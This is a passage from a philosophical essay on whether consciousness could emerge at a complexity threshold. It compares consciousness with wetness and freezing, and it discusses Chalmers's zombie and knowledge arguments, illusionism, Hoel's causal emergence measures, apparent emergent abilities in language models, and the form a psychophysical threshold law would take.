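A property may also meet Bedau's definition but not Chalmers's. A knife's ability to slice bread surprises nobody, yet Bedau accepts that it may be weakly emergent, since there may be no way to derive it from the knife's molecules without simulating them. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what one cannot derive is still about knowledge. Bedau answers that whether a shorter derivation exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked for it. This seems right for the Game of Life, where the rules are exact. The dispute matters little for consciousness, because in every example on which Chalmers and Bedau agree, the property follows from the facts about the parts.

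### Wetness and freezing

Wetness follows from its parts too. Water is liquid when its molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but move fast enough to slide past one another. One molecule on its own can do neither. Whether the liquid then wets a surface depends on two energies. Let *C* be the energy needed to pull the liquid apart and *A* the energy needed to pull it off the surface, both for the same area. A drop meets the surface at an angle θ, where

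cos θ = 2*A*/*C* − 1

When *A* is half of *C*, the angle is 90° and the drop beads up, roughly as water does on wax. As *A* approaches *C*, the angle falls to zero and the drop spreads into a film, as water nearly does on clean glass. Someone who knew the forces between the molecules could calculate both energies and deduce that the glass gets wet.

Chalmers (2002) points out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that if nobody could deduce how water appears to people, that would just be the problem of consciousness again. The analogy between consciousness and wetness therefore has to rely on wetness as a physical property, not on how it feels on the skin.

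Freezing has a sharper threshold. Molecules in ice have less energy than in the liquid because they hold one another more tightly, but in the liquid they can take up many more arrangements, which gives it a higher entropy. The balance between these depends on the temperature *T*. Per mole of water, the liquid's free energy exceeds that of ice by

Δ*G* = Δ*H* − *T*Δ*S*

where Δ*H*, the difference in energy, is about 6,010 joules and Δ*S*, the difference in entropy, is about 22.0 joules per kelvin. Ice is the stable form when Δ*G* is positive. Ten degrees below freezing, at 263 K, it is about +224 joules, and ten degrees above, at 283 K, it is about −216. It passes through zero at 273 K, which is 0 °C.

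Δ*G* changes smoothly throughout, but freezing is abrupt because a tiny bias in each molecule adds up to near certainty in a large number of them. A hundredth of a degree below the freezing point, the odds in favour of ice in a sample of *n* molecules are roughly *e* to the power 0.000097*n*. With a thousand molecules, the odds are 1.1 to 1. With a million, which is still a droplet too small to see, they are about 10⁴² to 1. The calculation ignores effects at the surface of the droplet and the time that ice takes to start forming, but it shows why the change is so sharp.

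*Emergence*, a survey of the philosophical literature, lists phase transitions such as freezing among the usual examples of weak emergence, along with traffic jams and flocks of birds. These examples support the premise that complex systems gain new properties at thresholds, but not the idea that a threshold can produce something that does not follow from the parts. People sometimes cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" for that idea. In *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, a podcast episode, Carroll suspects that they have read only the title. Anderson insisted that the behaviour of large systems in principle follows from the laws of their parts. He denied only that starting from those laws is a good way to study large systems.

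### Carroll and Parola's types of emergence

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to sort cases of emergence without relying on anyone's surprise. They compare a small-scale theory of a system with a large-scale one. Each has a set of possible states and a rule for how states change, and a map Φ assigns large-scale states to small-scale ones. If *m* moves a small-scale state *a* one step forward in time and *M* does the same for a large-scale state, the large-scale theory emerges when

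Φ(*m*(*a*)) = *M*(Φ(*a*))

When a large-scale theory holds, letting the parts change and then summarizing the result gives the same answer as summarizing first and then applying the large-scale rule. Suppose the summary of a grid in the Game of Life is just the glider's position and phase. Running the game for four steps and then noting the position gives the same result as noting the position first and moving it one cell diagonally. This stops working when the glider hits something, but Carroll and Parola require a large-scale theory to hold only within certain limits.

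| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The small-scale state has no division into parts | Everyday mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Large things consist of nearby small ones, and the map is a short formula | Fluids from molecules |
| 1b | As in 1a, but the map is hardly shorter than a full list of cases | Gliders from cells |
| 2 | Large-scale states depend on many scattered parts at once | Mental states from neurons |
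| 3 | The large-scale theory has quantities that the small-scale state does not fix | Chalmers's view of consciousness |

Wetness belongs in type 1a, and freezing presumably does too, since density, pressure and order are averages over nearby molecules. The distinction between 1a and 1b uses Kolmogorov complexity in place of surprise. The glider is a mild example of 1b, because even the full list of its shapes is short. Everything up to type 2 is weak emergence, and type 3 is close to strong emergence.

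Carroll and Parola put both Searle's account of consciousness and integrated information theory in type 2, because a mental state belongs to the brain as a whole rather than to a small group of neurons. This would make consciousness weakly emergent on both accounts. But the classification takes the map Φ as given. For a fluid, the map follows from what the terms mean, since density is mass divided by volume. For consciousness, researchers would have to find out which brain states go with which experiences, partly by asking people. Even a perfect list of these matches would not show that the experiences followed from the physics. Chalmers also thinks that brain states fix experiences, by a law of nature, so there could be a complete list on his view as well. The types are useful for separating fluids from gliders, but they leave open whether anyone could deduce consciousness from a brain.

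### The argument from structure and dynamics

Chalmers argues that nobody could. His argument goes as follows:

1. A physical description of a system describes its structure and dynamics.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about consciousness are not just facts about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody could deduce the facts about consciousness from a physical description.

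Structure here includes how things are arranged in space and time, and quantities such as mass and charge, which physics defines by their role in what happens. Dynamics is how structure changes. The path of a glider and the freezing of water are both facts about structure and dynamics, which is why they follow from facts about cells and molecules. If the argument works, it applies at every level of complexity. Adding neurons or connections to a system adds more facts about structure and dynamics, and crossing a threshold produces a new pattern of activity.

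One objection to the premise about physical descriptions is that physics isn't finished. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, and that there is no reason to expect future theories to introduce anything else. He takes another objection more seriously. Physics describes what mass and charge do, but perhaps they also have an intrinsic nature apart from what they do. A description that included those natures would go beyond structure, and facts about consciousness might follow from it. This would preserve deducibility but weaken the threshold claim, because experience would then depend on what matter is like in itself and not only on how complex its organization is.

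A defender of the threshold claim could also challenge the premise about deduction by arguing that structure explains representation or information, which in turn explains experience. Chalmers thinks this argument relies on an ambiguity. In one sense, a system represents an apple if it responds to apples in suitable ways. Structure and dynamics can explain that, but it doesn't follow that the system experiences anything. In another sense, representing an apple means having an experience as of an apple. Explaining this kind of representation would explain some experience, but nobody has deduced it from structure. He says "information" is ambiguous in the same way.

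The premises also have a technical problem. Roelofs writes in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that Chalmers counts facts about space as structural but later defines spatial terms by the experiences that spatial things cause. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that some structural facts would then trivially imply facts about experience. Roelofs answers that a small change to the wording of the premise avoids this and is not ad hoc. The objection is fair, but it is about how Chalmers defines space and would not help anyone deduce from a brain scan that someone is in pain.

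### The colour-blind scientist and the physical duplicate

Most of the disagreement is about the premise that facts about consciousness go beyond structure and dynamics. Chalmers supports it with two thought experiments. In one, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like.

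The story is meant to show that complete physical knowledge and perfect reasoning are not enough to deduce a fact about experience. C. D. Broad made a similar point in 1925, when he wrote that even a "mathematical archangel" could not deduce the smell of ammonia from knowledge of its atoms. Weakly emergent facts can be found by simulation, so someone who wonders what the R pentomino will do can run the game and look. But if Mary simulated a brain seeing red, neuron by neuron, she would get more facts about neurons, which she could have had already.

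The other thought experiment is about a zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last molecule, that talks and acts just like the person but has no experiences. Nobody in this debate thinks that zombies exist, and Chalmers thinks that the laws of nature probably rule them out. He claims only that one can suppose without contradiction that *P* is true and *Q* is false, where *P* is the whole physical truth about the world and *Q* is some truth about experience. By contrast, someone who described every molecule in a lake and then denied that there was any water in it would be contradicting themselves. The thought experiment therefore tests whether truths about experience can be deduced from physical truths. It also works if the duplicate has experiences that differ from the original's.

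This is enough to rule out weak emergence, but Chalmers goes further. He argues that if a zombie is conceivable, then one could have existed, perhaps under other laws of nature, and so consciousness must be something over and above the physical. One can reject this further step and still accept that consciousness is not deducible.

The wetness analogy fails for anyone who accepts the whole argument. *Experience and the physical*, a reply to the philosopher Galen Strawson, reports his claim that experience cannot emerge from parts that lack it in the way that liquidity emerges from molecules. Strawson (2006) holds that experience is physical and more certain than anything else, and concludes that at least some of the basic ingredients of matter must already involve experience. Chalmers instead proposes adding psychophysical laws, which would make consciousness strongly emergent.

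### Is there anything left to explain?

Functionalists and illusionists deny that facts about consciousness go beyond structure and function. The functionalists meant here hold that being conscious just is having certain capacities, such as using information, controlling one's behaviour and reporting one's own states. This is a claim about what "conscious" means, which computational functionalism need not make. Illusionists say that people have only these capacities, but that their brains represent them as having something more. On either view, Mary gains at most an ability, such as recognizing or imagining red, and the zombie is not conceivable once one has thought it through.

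Their usual argument is an analogy with life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that a vitalist, someone who thought living things need a special principle, might have insisted that life posed a "hard problem" beyond explaining growth, metabolism and reproduction, and would have been wrong. Chalmers answers that the actual vitalists doubted that physics could explain the functions themselves, and their doubts ended when it did. With consciousness, he argues, there seems to be something to explain besides the functions, and everyone has evidence of it from their own experience. He seems to be right about the history, so Dennett's analogy shows that people can be wrong about what science will explain, but it gives little reason to think they are wrong about what needs explaining.

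Functionalists and illusionists have a better argument, based on our beliefs about consciousness. A zombie would insist that it was conscious and write the same papers on the subject as its conscious twin. Physical processes would explain all of this, and the same processes occur in us, so they ask why we should trust our conviction that there is something more. Chalmers agrees that this argument deserves extended discussion. He replies that explaining what people say removes only the evidence we get from observing others, not the evidence of our own experience. But a zombie would give the same reply, for the same physical reasons. Chalmers can say that the zombie would be wrong and he is right, but nothing either of them could say would show it. He admits that at this point the dispute usually comes down to intuition. He says most philosophers and scientists share his, but that is weak evidence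 if illusionists are right about where the intuition comes from.

If functionalism is right, the wetness analogy is sound. Consciousness would follow from what neurons do, and a sharp threshold for it would be no stranger than a freezing point. But the analogy cannot show that functionalism is right, because anyone who draws it already assumes that structure can account for consciousness.

Some physicalists take a middle position, accepting that the gap is real for now but hoping that science will eventually close it. Thomas Nagel compares people today with the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Colin McGinn thinks there is an answer that human minds may never grasp. On these views, the wetness analogy depends on an explanation we don't yet have. The analogy would be more convincing if someone could say roughly what the missing deduction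 would look like. Long before anyone could calculate water's freezing point, it was clear enough that an explanation of freezing would have to show why the parts of water stop flowing past one another. Chalmers argues that new facts about structure and dynamics would leave the same gap for consciousness, so the middle position becomes either functionalism or a theory of the intrinsic nature of matter.

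### A gap in concepts but not in nature

Another group of physicalists accepts that nobody could deduce consciousness from the physical facts, but denies that this makes consciousness something extra. The simplest version identifies experiences with brain processes. In *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*, Smart (2006) says that experiences exist because they are brain processes, and that they have no non-physical properties. People discovered empirically that water is H₂O, although the two concepts are different, and they might discover in the same way that a pain is a certain brain process. Zombies would then be conceivable but impossible, and Mary would learn a new concept for a fact she already knew.

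Chalmers objects that the identity between pain and a brain process is unlike the identity between water and H₂O. Someone who knew the complete physical truth could deduce that water is H₂O by working out which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain. The identity between pain and a brain process could not be deduced this way. It would be a basic principle, and everywhere else in science basic principles are laws of nature. Each side uses Bertrand Russell's phrase about the advantage of "theft over honest toil" against the other. Smart applies it to Strawson's treatment of experience as a basic term of physics, and Chalmers applies it to physicalists who treat the identity as basic.

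Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker reply that truths about water are not deducible from physics either, since nobody can define "water" in terms of particles. If they are right, wetness can't be deduced from physics any more than consciousness can. Chalmers and Jackson answer that no definition is needed, as long as someone who knew all the physical facts could tell where the water was. This seems reasonable, since people can recognize many things they can't define.

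Brian Loar offers a more promising reply. He accepts that the identity is unlike others and explains this by the way people think about their experiences. They recognize an experience by having it, not through a description, so no amount of description would lead Mary to the concept. The gap would then be a fact about human concepts. Chalmers worries about how such a concept and a concept from neuroscience could pick out the same thing. A gardener and a geneticist can both refer to one plant because the gardener recognizes it by its look, which is a feature of the plant the geneticist studies. But whatever feels like pain is pain, so the feeling by which people recognize pain can't be separated from the pain itself.

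Chalmers relies on the same point when he moves from what is conceivable to what is possible. People can imagine water turning out not to be H₂O. Chalmers says they are imagining something possible but misdescribing it, since there could have been a world with some other clear liquid in its lakes. He thinks the zombie can't be redescribed in this way, because anything that seemed conscious to itself would be conscious. He allows one exception, in which the zombie shares a person's structure but not the intrinsic nature of the matter. Loar's supporters can still reply that consciousness is a special case, and that their account predicts it would be. Chalmers calls this one of the key areas of the debate, and it is the physicalist's best chance of accepting the gap without giving up physicalism.

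On this view, consciousness is physical and needs no extra law, like wetness, but unlike wetness it cannot be deduced from the facts about the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak from strong emergence by whether a phenomenon is compatible with physicalism, so by its definition consciousness would be weakly emergent. If weak emergence instead requires deducibility, consciousness does not qualify. Researchers might still discover that only systems above a certain level of complexity are conscious, but they could not calculate that level from the facts about the parts, the way one can calculate the freezing point of water.

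## Whether emergent patterns and thresholds depend on who describes them

Another argument against treating consciousness as weakly emergent leaves open whether anyone could deduce experience from physics. It relies instead on the idea that emergence depends on an observer:

1. Weakly emergent properties are relative to a describer's interests and abilities.
2. Consciousness is not relative to any describer.
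3. So consciousness is not weakly emergent.

This argument resembles Searle's objection to information-based theories, with patterns in place of information. If it works, the comparison with wetness fails even for someone who thinks physics will one day explain everything about the brain.

### Emergence as a psychological property

A note that Chalmers wrote as a graduate student in 1990, later printed at the end of *Varieties of Emergence*, supports the first premise. He wrote that people call a property emergent partly because it interests them and partly because they find it hard to deduce from the level below. One of his examples is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, a figure that follows from the design although no designer chose it. He ended up favouring two definitions of emergence. The first is that simple parts combined in simple ways produce something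 complex and interesting. The second, which is broader, is that a designed system has interesting properties that its designer wasn't aiming for.

The second definition also covers evolution, if we treat evolution as a kind of designer. We would call intelligence emergent if we think of evolution as designing genes, but not if we think of it as designing organisms, because intelligence would be one of the goals. How we describe evolution changes the label but not the intelligence. Similarly, an eclipse surprises people who have no almanac, but the moon's position doesn't depend on what they know.

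If the first premise is only about the label "emergent", the conclusion does not follow. A pain could exist whatever anyone thinks of it and still be an unexpected result of what neurons do. Chalmers suggests in his note that consciousness seems emergent because it is a by-product of selection for intelligence. Bedau's definition replaces surprise with the need for a simulation, so even the label does not depend on the observer. The conclusion requires a stronger first premise, that the high-level properties themselves exist only relative to a describer.

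### Real patterns and intrinsic emergence

Dennett rejected that stronger claim in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a bit map, which lists every element one by one, even if nobody has found that shorter description.

Recording the state of every cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 Game of Life grid takes a million bits. If the grid is empty except for a glider, listing the five live cells takes about 100 bits, at about 20 bits per cell. In a language with a term for gliders, 24 bits are enough, with 20 for the position and 2 each for the direction and phase. The same 24 bits also determine where the glider will be a thousand steps later, and none of this depends on anyone looking at the grid.

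Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, quotes a stricter definition of a real pattern from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. The pattern must support predictions from at least one physically possible perspective, and some aspect of the thing must be impossible to track without the pattern. The perspective only has to be possible, so the pattern doesn't depend on any actual observer.

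The length of a description still depends on the language used, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity. The same data can also contain several real patterns. Dennett accepted that two people might compress the same data differently, one tolerating more errors to get a shorter description, and that both could be right. Dewhurst cites the philosopher Holly Andersen, who similarly allows that people with different goals may divide the world into different patterns, though she regards patterns as objective.

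A brain contains real patterns at the level of single neurons, groups of neurons and whole regions, and researchers choose among them according to what they want to predict. Whether someone is in pain does not seem to depend on that choice. A defender of weak emergence therefore has to explain what makes one of these patterns the conscious one.

In 1994 the physicist James Crutchfield distinguished patterns that matter only to an outside observer from patterns that affect what happens inside the system. He called the second kind intrinsic emergence. His example was a market in which prices arise from the decisions of many traders, who then base their next decisions on the prices. No economist has to describe the prices for this to happen. But traders are conscious interpreters, so a thermostat is a clearer example. As Hoel (2025) points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, many arrangements of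 the molecules in a room give the same reading of 20 °C. If the thermostat controls a heater, the average motion of the molecules affects the room whether or not anyone has a concept of temperature.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use a similar criterion in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They think the best evidence for emergence through compression is that a system works directly with its own coarse-grained variables, as animals do in perception. A possible artificial case is a language model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compressed model of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this case because another study described the internal model as a large bag of heuristics, and they think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it to predict moves.

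The thermostat example refutes the stronger first premise, since it shows that some high-level properties have effects even when no one describes them. But it does little to support the threshold claim. Few people think a thermostat is conscious, so anyone defending that claim still has to say which internal uses of a pattern involve experience.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to calculate which level of description has the strongest causal relationships, so that the choice would not depend on anyone's interests. His original measure, effective information, uses imagined interventions. One puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and works out how many bits the starting state gives about the next one:

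*EI* = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the starting state)

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with a probability of 1/7. Once in the eighth, it always stays there.

Suppose each state has a probability of 1/8 at the start. Each of the first seven then has a probability of 7 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/8 at the next step, and so does the eighth. The entropy of the next state is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the system started in one of the first seven states, log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain about where it goes, and if it started in the eighth, none remains. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so

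*EI* = 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits

If we group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B, A always leads to A, and B to B. If A and B each have a starting probability of 1/2, the entropy of the next state is 1 bit. Knowing the starting state removes all of that uncertainty, so *EI* is 1 bit. The two-state description leaves out most of the detail but has a higher *EI* than the eight-state one. Hoel calls this causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code, which makes a noisy channel reliable by giving up some of the distinctions between signals.

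The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the comparison changes the starting probabilities. If each of the eight states has a probability of 1/8, then A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2. With the same starting probabilities in both descriptions, the gain disappears:

| Starting probabilities | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
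|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for each of the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 for A, shared equally by its seven states, and 1/2 for B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Aaronson says this has to happen. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group it belongs to, so the exact state can never be less informative about the future than the group.

Hoel anticipated the complaint that an experimenter imposes the interventions. He replied that nature may also act on a system with statistical regularity, and that some of these natural inputs may correspond to a coarse description. Aaronson answers that nature could supply many other distributions. A better defence is that scientists treat the states of a coarse description equally. To test whether a switch controls a light, an experimenter tries it on and off about equally often, without counting the arrangements of atoms that make up each position.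 *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, adds that uniform interventions make the measure depend only on the system's mechanism and not on how often its states occur. These are good reasons to use uniform interventions at a given level, but they don't remove Aaronson's objection, because the extra 0.46 bits still come from changing the interventions.

The result also depends on the list of states. Suppose the eighth state turns out to be seven states, among which the system moves at random. The detailed description now has fourteen states, and its effective information is log₂ 14 − log₂ 7 = 1 bit. This equals the score of the two-state description, so describing one state more finely has removed the causal emergence.

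Hoel's method can even favour grouping states that have different effects. In another of his examples, the first seven states differ in where they lead, but merging them still raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the criticism that such a grouping distorts the system it describes. Later versions of the theory require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to an accuracy that someone has to choose.

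### Hoel's 2025 revision

In a blog post about his revised theory, Hoel, in *Now published*, admits that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws", particularly in effective information. The new version is based on two quantities. Determinism measures how far the present state settles the next one, and specificity measures how far different states lead to different results. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

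determinism + specificity − 1

For uniform interventions on *n* states, this equals effective information divided by log₂ *n*. The eight-state description scores 0.54/3 = 0.18 and the two-state description scores 1. If the eighth state is split into seven, the detailed description scores 1/3.81 = 0.26, so the two-state description still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

The revision also gives a gain when the starting probabilities match. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) had already conceded Aaronson's point for overall effective information, while finding gains on other measures. With probabilities of 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B, the two-state description scores 0.54 on the new measure, against 0.18 for the eight-state one. Both scores come from the same 0.54 bits, divided by the maximum number of bits needed to specify a state, which is 1 for two states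 and 3 for eight. In this example, the gain reflects how much of a description's detail affects what happens next, which is a fact about the system, but only relative to a way of dividing it into states.

In his revised theory, Hoel follows a path from the finest description of a system to a coarser one and credits each level with whatever it adds to the score, where he previously looked for a single best level. Someone has to choose the path, which he counts as a limitation, although he proposes a rule for choosing it. He also accepts that a system has no causal emergence if its finest description is fully deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. If fundamental physics is like that, causal emergence appears only in models that leave something out. He replies that nearly all causal models leave something out, since a model of the whole universe would have nobody outside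 it to intervene.

Dewhurst concludes that Hoel's original measure identifies real patterns rather than new causal powers, because any intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on the detailed states beneath it. This seems right, and it applies to the revision too. It gives the first premise only limited support. Once someone has fixed the states and the interventions, everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer, whatever their interests. But the calculation doesn't determine which states matter for consciousness, so it can't by itself identify the conscious pattern in a brain.

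### Thresholds that come from the measure

A threshold can depend on the choice of measure even when the underlying change is gradual. Large language models, which learn to predict text, provide an example. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, and they called these abilities emergent. Krakauer and colleagues describe a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

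In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An answer with one wrong digit counts as entirely wrong, so steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden gain. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability *p*³. On that assumption, one can work back from the reported scores:

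| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The gain per doubling in size rises from about 6 to 19 percentage points for whole answers but falls from about 19 to 13 for single digits. The last column is illustrative, not measured, but it shows how requiring three correct digits at once could produce the apparent jump.

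Researchers have since questioned how far this explanation extends to other abilities. Krakauer and colleagues instead argue that a jump in accuracy, even a genuine one, is not emergence. A program may fail until a programmer adds the last line and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergent. Conversely, fluids follow simple large-scale laws without any abrupt change. For emergence, Krakauer and colleagues require at least a new internal organization that allows a simpler description of the system, one that still predicts what the system does. On this view, test scores alone aren't enough to determine whether something has emerged.

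Some thresholds do not depend on which property is chosen to measure them. When water freezes, its density, its rigidity and the energy it holds all change at the same temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence after all?*, gives the example of a fridge magnet, which loses its magnetism at around 450 °C. The loss is continuous, but near that temperature the distance over which the atoms influence one another grows without limit. Rizi agrees that what people call emergent usually depends on their knowledge and tools, but holds that such physical signs make emergence more than a matter of opinion.

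Evidence about consciousness can have the same problem as the addition scores. If researchers wake volunteers and ask whether they were conscious, a yes-or-no answer makes any gradual change look like a step. To show a real threshold, they would need several graded measures that changed abruptly together. The perturbational complexity index does not show such an abrupt change, since lightly sedated volunteers had intermediate scores.

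### Denying that consciousness is observer-independent

The second premise fits the definition of phenomenal consciousness, which leaves no role for an outside describer. Most people in this debate accept the premise, but illusionists reject its assumption that phenomenal consciousness exists.

Illusionists hold that brains only represent themselves as having phenomenal consciousness, so there is no observer-independent fact about what a pain feels like. One objection is that anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain, so the illusion would itself be an experience. Illusionists reply that "seeming" means only forming a judgement or representation, which needs no feeling.

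To establish this, illusionists would have to find the mechanism that makes people judge that they have experiences no physical description captures, and show that this mechanism would produce the judgement even if it were false. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who defends illusionism, calls explaining the illusion the view's main task, and nobody has yet completed it. If illusionists succeeded, defenders of the threshold claim would have to restate it as a claim about when systems begin to represent themselves as conscious, because no amount of complexity can produce phenomenal consciousness if it doesn't exist.

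In a 2022 paper, the physicist Nir Lahav and the philosopher Zachariah Neemeh propose that whether a system is conscious depends on the frame of reference, as does whether an object is moving. In a person's own frame there is a feeling of pain, while in the frame of a scientist examining the person's brain there is only neural activity. Lahav and Neemeh hold that both descriptions are correct and that neither frame has priority.

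Even if they are right, the feeling is relative to the sufferer's own frame, not to anyone's interests or choice of words. The theory therefore preserves most of the second premise's intended meaning, that a person's pain does not depend on an outside describer.

Lahav and Neemeh would also have to show that the two frames differ in more than what each observer can access. A scientist can't feel someone else's pain, but the pain could still be present in the scientist's frame. Physics has a rule for converting measurements of motion from one frame to another. At everyday speeds, a passenger walking forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. A comparable rule for consciousness would derive what someone feels from a description of their brain, and Chalmers says nobody could make that deduction.

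## Strong emergence and the laws a consciousness threshold would need

Consciousness might have a complexity threshold even if nobody could deduce what a person feels from a description of their brain. A basic law of nature could make experience accompany any matter that reaches a certain complexity. Consciousness would then be strongly emergent, and defenders of the threshold claim would have to say what the law is.

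### Laws between levels

Broad described what such laws would look like in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He arranged material things in orders, with the things in each order made of things from the order below, as living bodies are made of chemical compounds. A trans-ordinal law connects two neighbouring orders. Under such a law, when things of the lower order combine in certain proportions and arrangements, the whole has a property that nobody could deduce from the parts, their arrangement and the laws that hold for simpler wholes.

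Broad saw nothing unscientific in this. Once people have discovered a trans-ordinal law, they can use it to make predictions and design experiments, like any other law. It differs only in that nobody can discover it before observing an example of the higher order. He knew of no reason to rule out unpredictable new behaviour at certain levels of complexity, and he suggested that the ability of living bodies to reproduce might be an example.

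C. D. Broad admitted that nobody can prove that a law about movement, such as breathing, is trans-ordinal. We may be unable to deduce the law from the behavior of the parts only because we don't know enough about their small-scale structure or because our mathematics is too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to close such gaps soon after Broad wrote, and his view lost popularity.

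Broad thought the laws for colours, smells and other sensory qualities were different, and he illustrated this with ammonia. He argued that someone with a perfect theory of atoms could work out what ammonia does to the nose and the nerves behind it, but not that it has a smell.

Chalmers keeps this part of Broad's view but rejects most of the rest. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. In his view, someone who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce all the other facts, including those of chemistry, biology and economics.

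A brain state could determine what someone feels even if nobody could deduce the feeling from the brain state alone. Basic physical laws work in a similar way. Nobody can deduce the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them without the law of gravitation, yet in our world the masses and distance determine the force. A psychophysical law would likewise ensure that two people with identical brains feel the same. Under other laws, a being with the same brain might feel something else, or nothing. *Emergence* illustrates this with a God who has created every particle and made the laws of physics true. If consciousness is strongly emergent, he must still add the laws that link brains to experience.

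### New qualities and new powers

A strongly emergent property could be a new quality, a new causal power, or both. *Emergence* uses water to illustrate causal powers. Water boils at 100 °C, while hydrogen sulphide, which is chemically similar, boils at about −60 °C. Physics explains the difference by the hydrogen bonds that attract water molecules to one another. If water had no such bonds but were still liquid at room temperature, physics would wrongly predict a gas, and water's power to hold together would be strongly emergent.

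A new quality need not make any prediction of physics wrong. The neurons of someone in pain could fire exactly as physics says they will, with the pain as an accompaniment. *Emergence* reserves the word "strong" for properties with new powers, but Chalmers uses it for qualities too. He separates four possibilities:

| | No new powers | New powers |
|---|---|---|
| No new qualities | All high-level facts follow from physics | Laws about large arrangements change how particles behave |
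| New qualities | Consciousness accompanies brain activity but changes nothing | Consciousness changes how particles behave |

Chalmers is confident only that there is a new quality. He thinks the most likely place for new powers is quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, the state of a particle usually changes smoothly but jumps when a measurement takes place, and nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If only certain large arrangements of matter can make a measurement, a law about those arrangements affects what particles do. If only conscious observers can make one, consciousness has physical effects. He regards both possibilities as open.

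### Writing out the law

"A system becomes conscious when it is complex enough" has too many gaps to be a law. A complete version would have roughly this form:

A system of kind *K* is conscious if and only if its *C*, measured at grain *g*, is at least *c*₀.

Defenders have to fill in all four letters. The quantity *C* cannot be entropy, which would make television static conscious. The complexity of behaviour is no better. Schleisman and Levin describe warehouse workers who are timed, rarely speak to one another, and follow instructions from scanners on their wrists and fingers. Aliens who saw only this might think the workers had simple minds or none. A measure of how the parts of a brain affect one another is more promising, but a law needs the quantity that consciousness depends on, and a measure that is only correlated with that quantity would fail in unfamiliar systems.

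The value *c*₀ would be a constant of nature, like the strength of gravity. Nothing would explain it, and people could only try to measure it. The freezing point of water, by contrast, follows from facts about the molecules. The cut-off of 0.31 for the perturbational complexity index is not a measurement of *c*₀, since it depends on a particular device and on the human cortex.

The law would also have to specify how finely to divide a system's states, and over what stretch of time to measure them, because whether the system feels anything cannot depend on how someone reads it. Suppose *c*₀ were half a bit of entropy per symbol. A system that produced an alternating string of zeros and ones would reach the threshold if someone read the string digit by digit, but not if they read it in pairs.

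Lastly, *K* has to specify which collections of matter count as systems. The entropies of independent systems add up. If *C* also added up, ten sleepers who each had a tenth of *c*₀ would reach it together, and the group would be conscious although nobody in it was. A law could exclude the group by requiring the parts to interact, but it would then have to specify how strongly.

Even a complete law of this form would let us predict only that there is some experience, not whether it is a pain or the smell of ammonia. It would be at most one of many laws needed. Broad expected many separate laws here because nobody could work out from knowledge of colour in general which vibration goes with sky-blue.

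The law could also make consciousness a matter of degree. Let *L* be the amount of consciousness. A step law sets *L* at 0 below *c*₀ and at 1 from there on. A ramp law keeps *L* at 0 up to *c*₀ and then lets it grow as *k*(*C* − *c*₀). A proportional law has no threshold and simply sets *L* = *kC*. With *c*₀ at 100 and *k* at 0.01, in arbitrary units, they give:

| Complexity *C* | Step law | Ramp law | Proportional law |
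|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Under the step law, a 2% increase in complexity that crosses the threshold takes a system from no consciousness to full consciousness. Under the ramp law, the same increase produces only a little consciousness. Under the proportional law, anything with a little complexity already has a little consciousness, so accepting this law means giving up the claim that consciousness first appears at a threshold of complexity.

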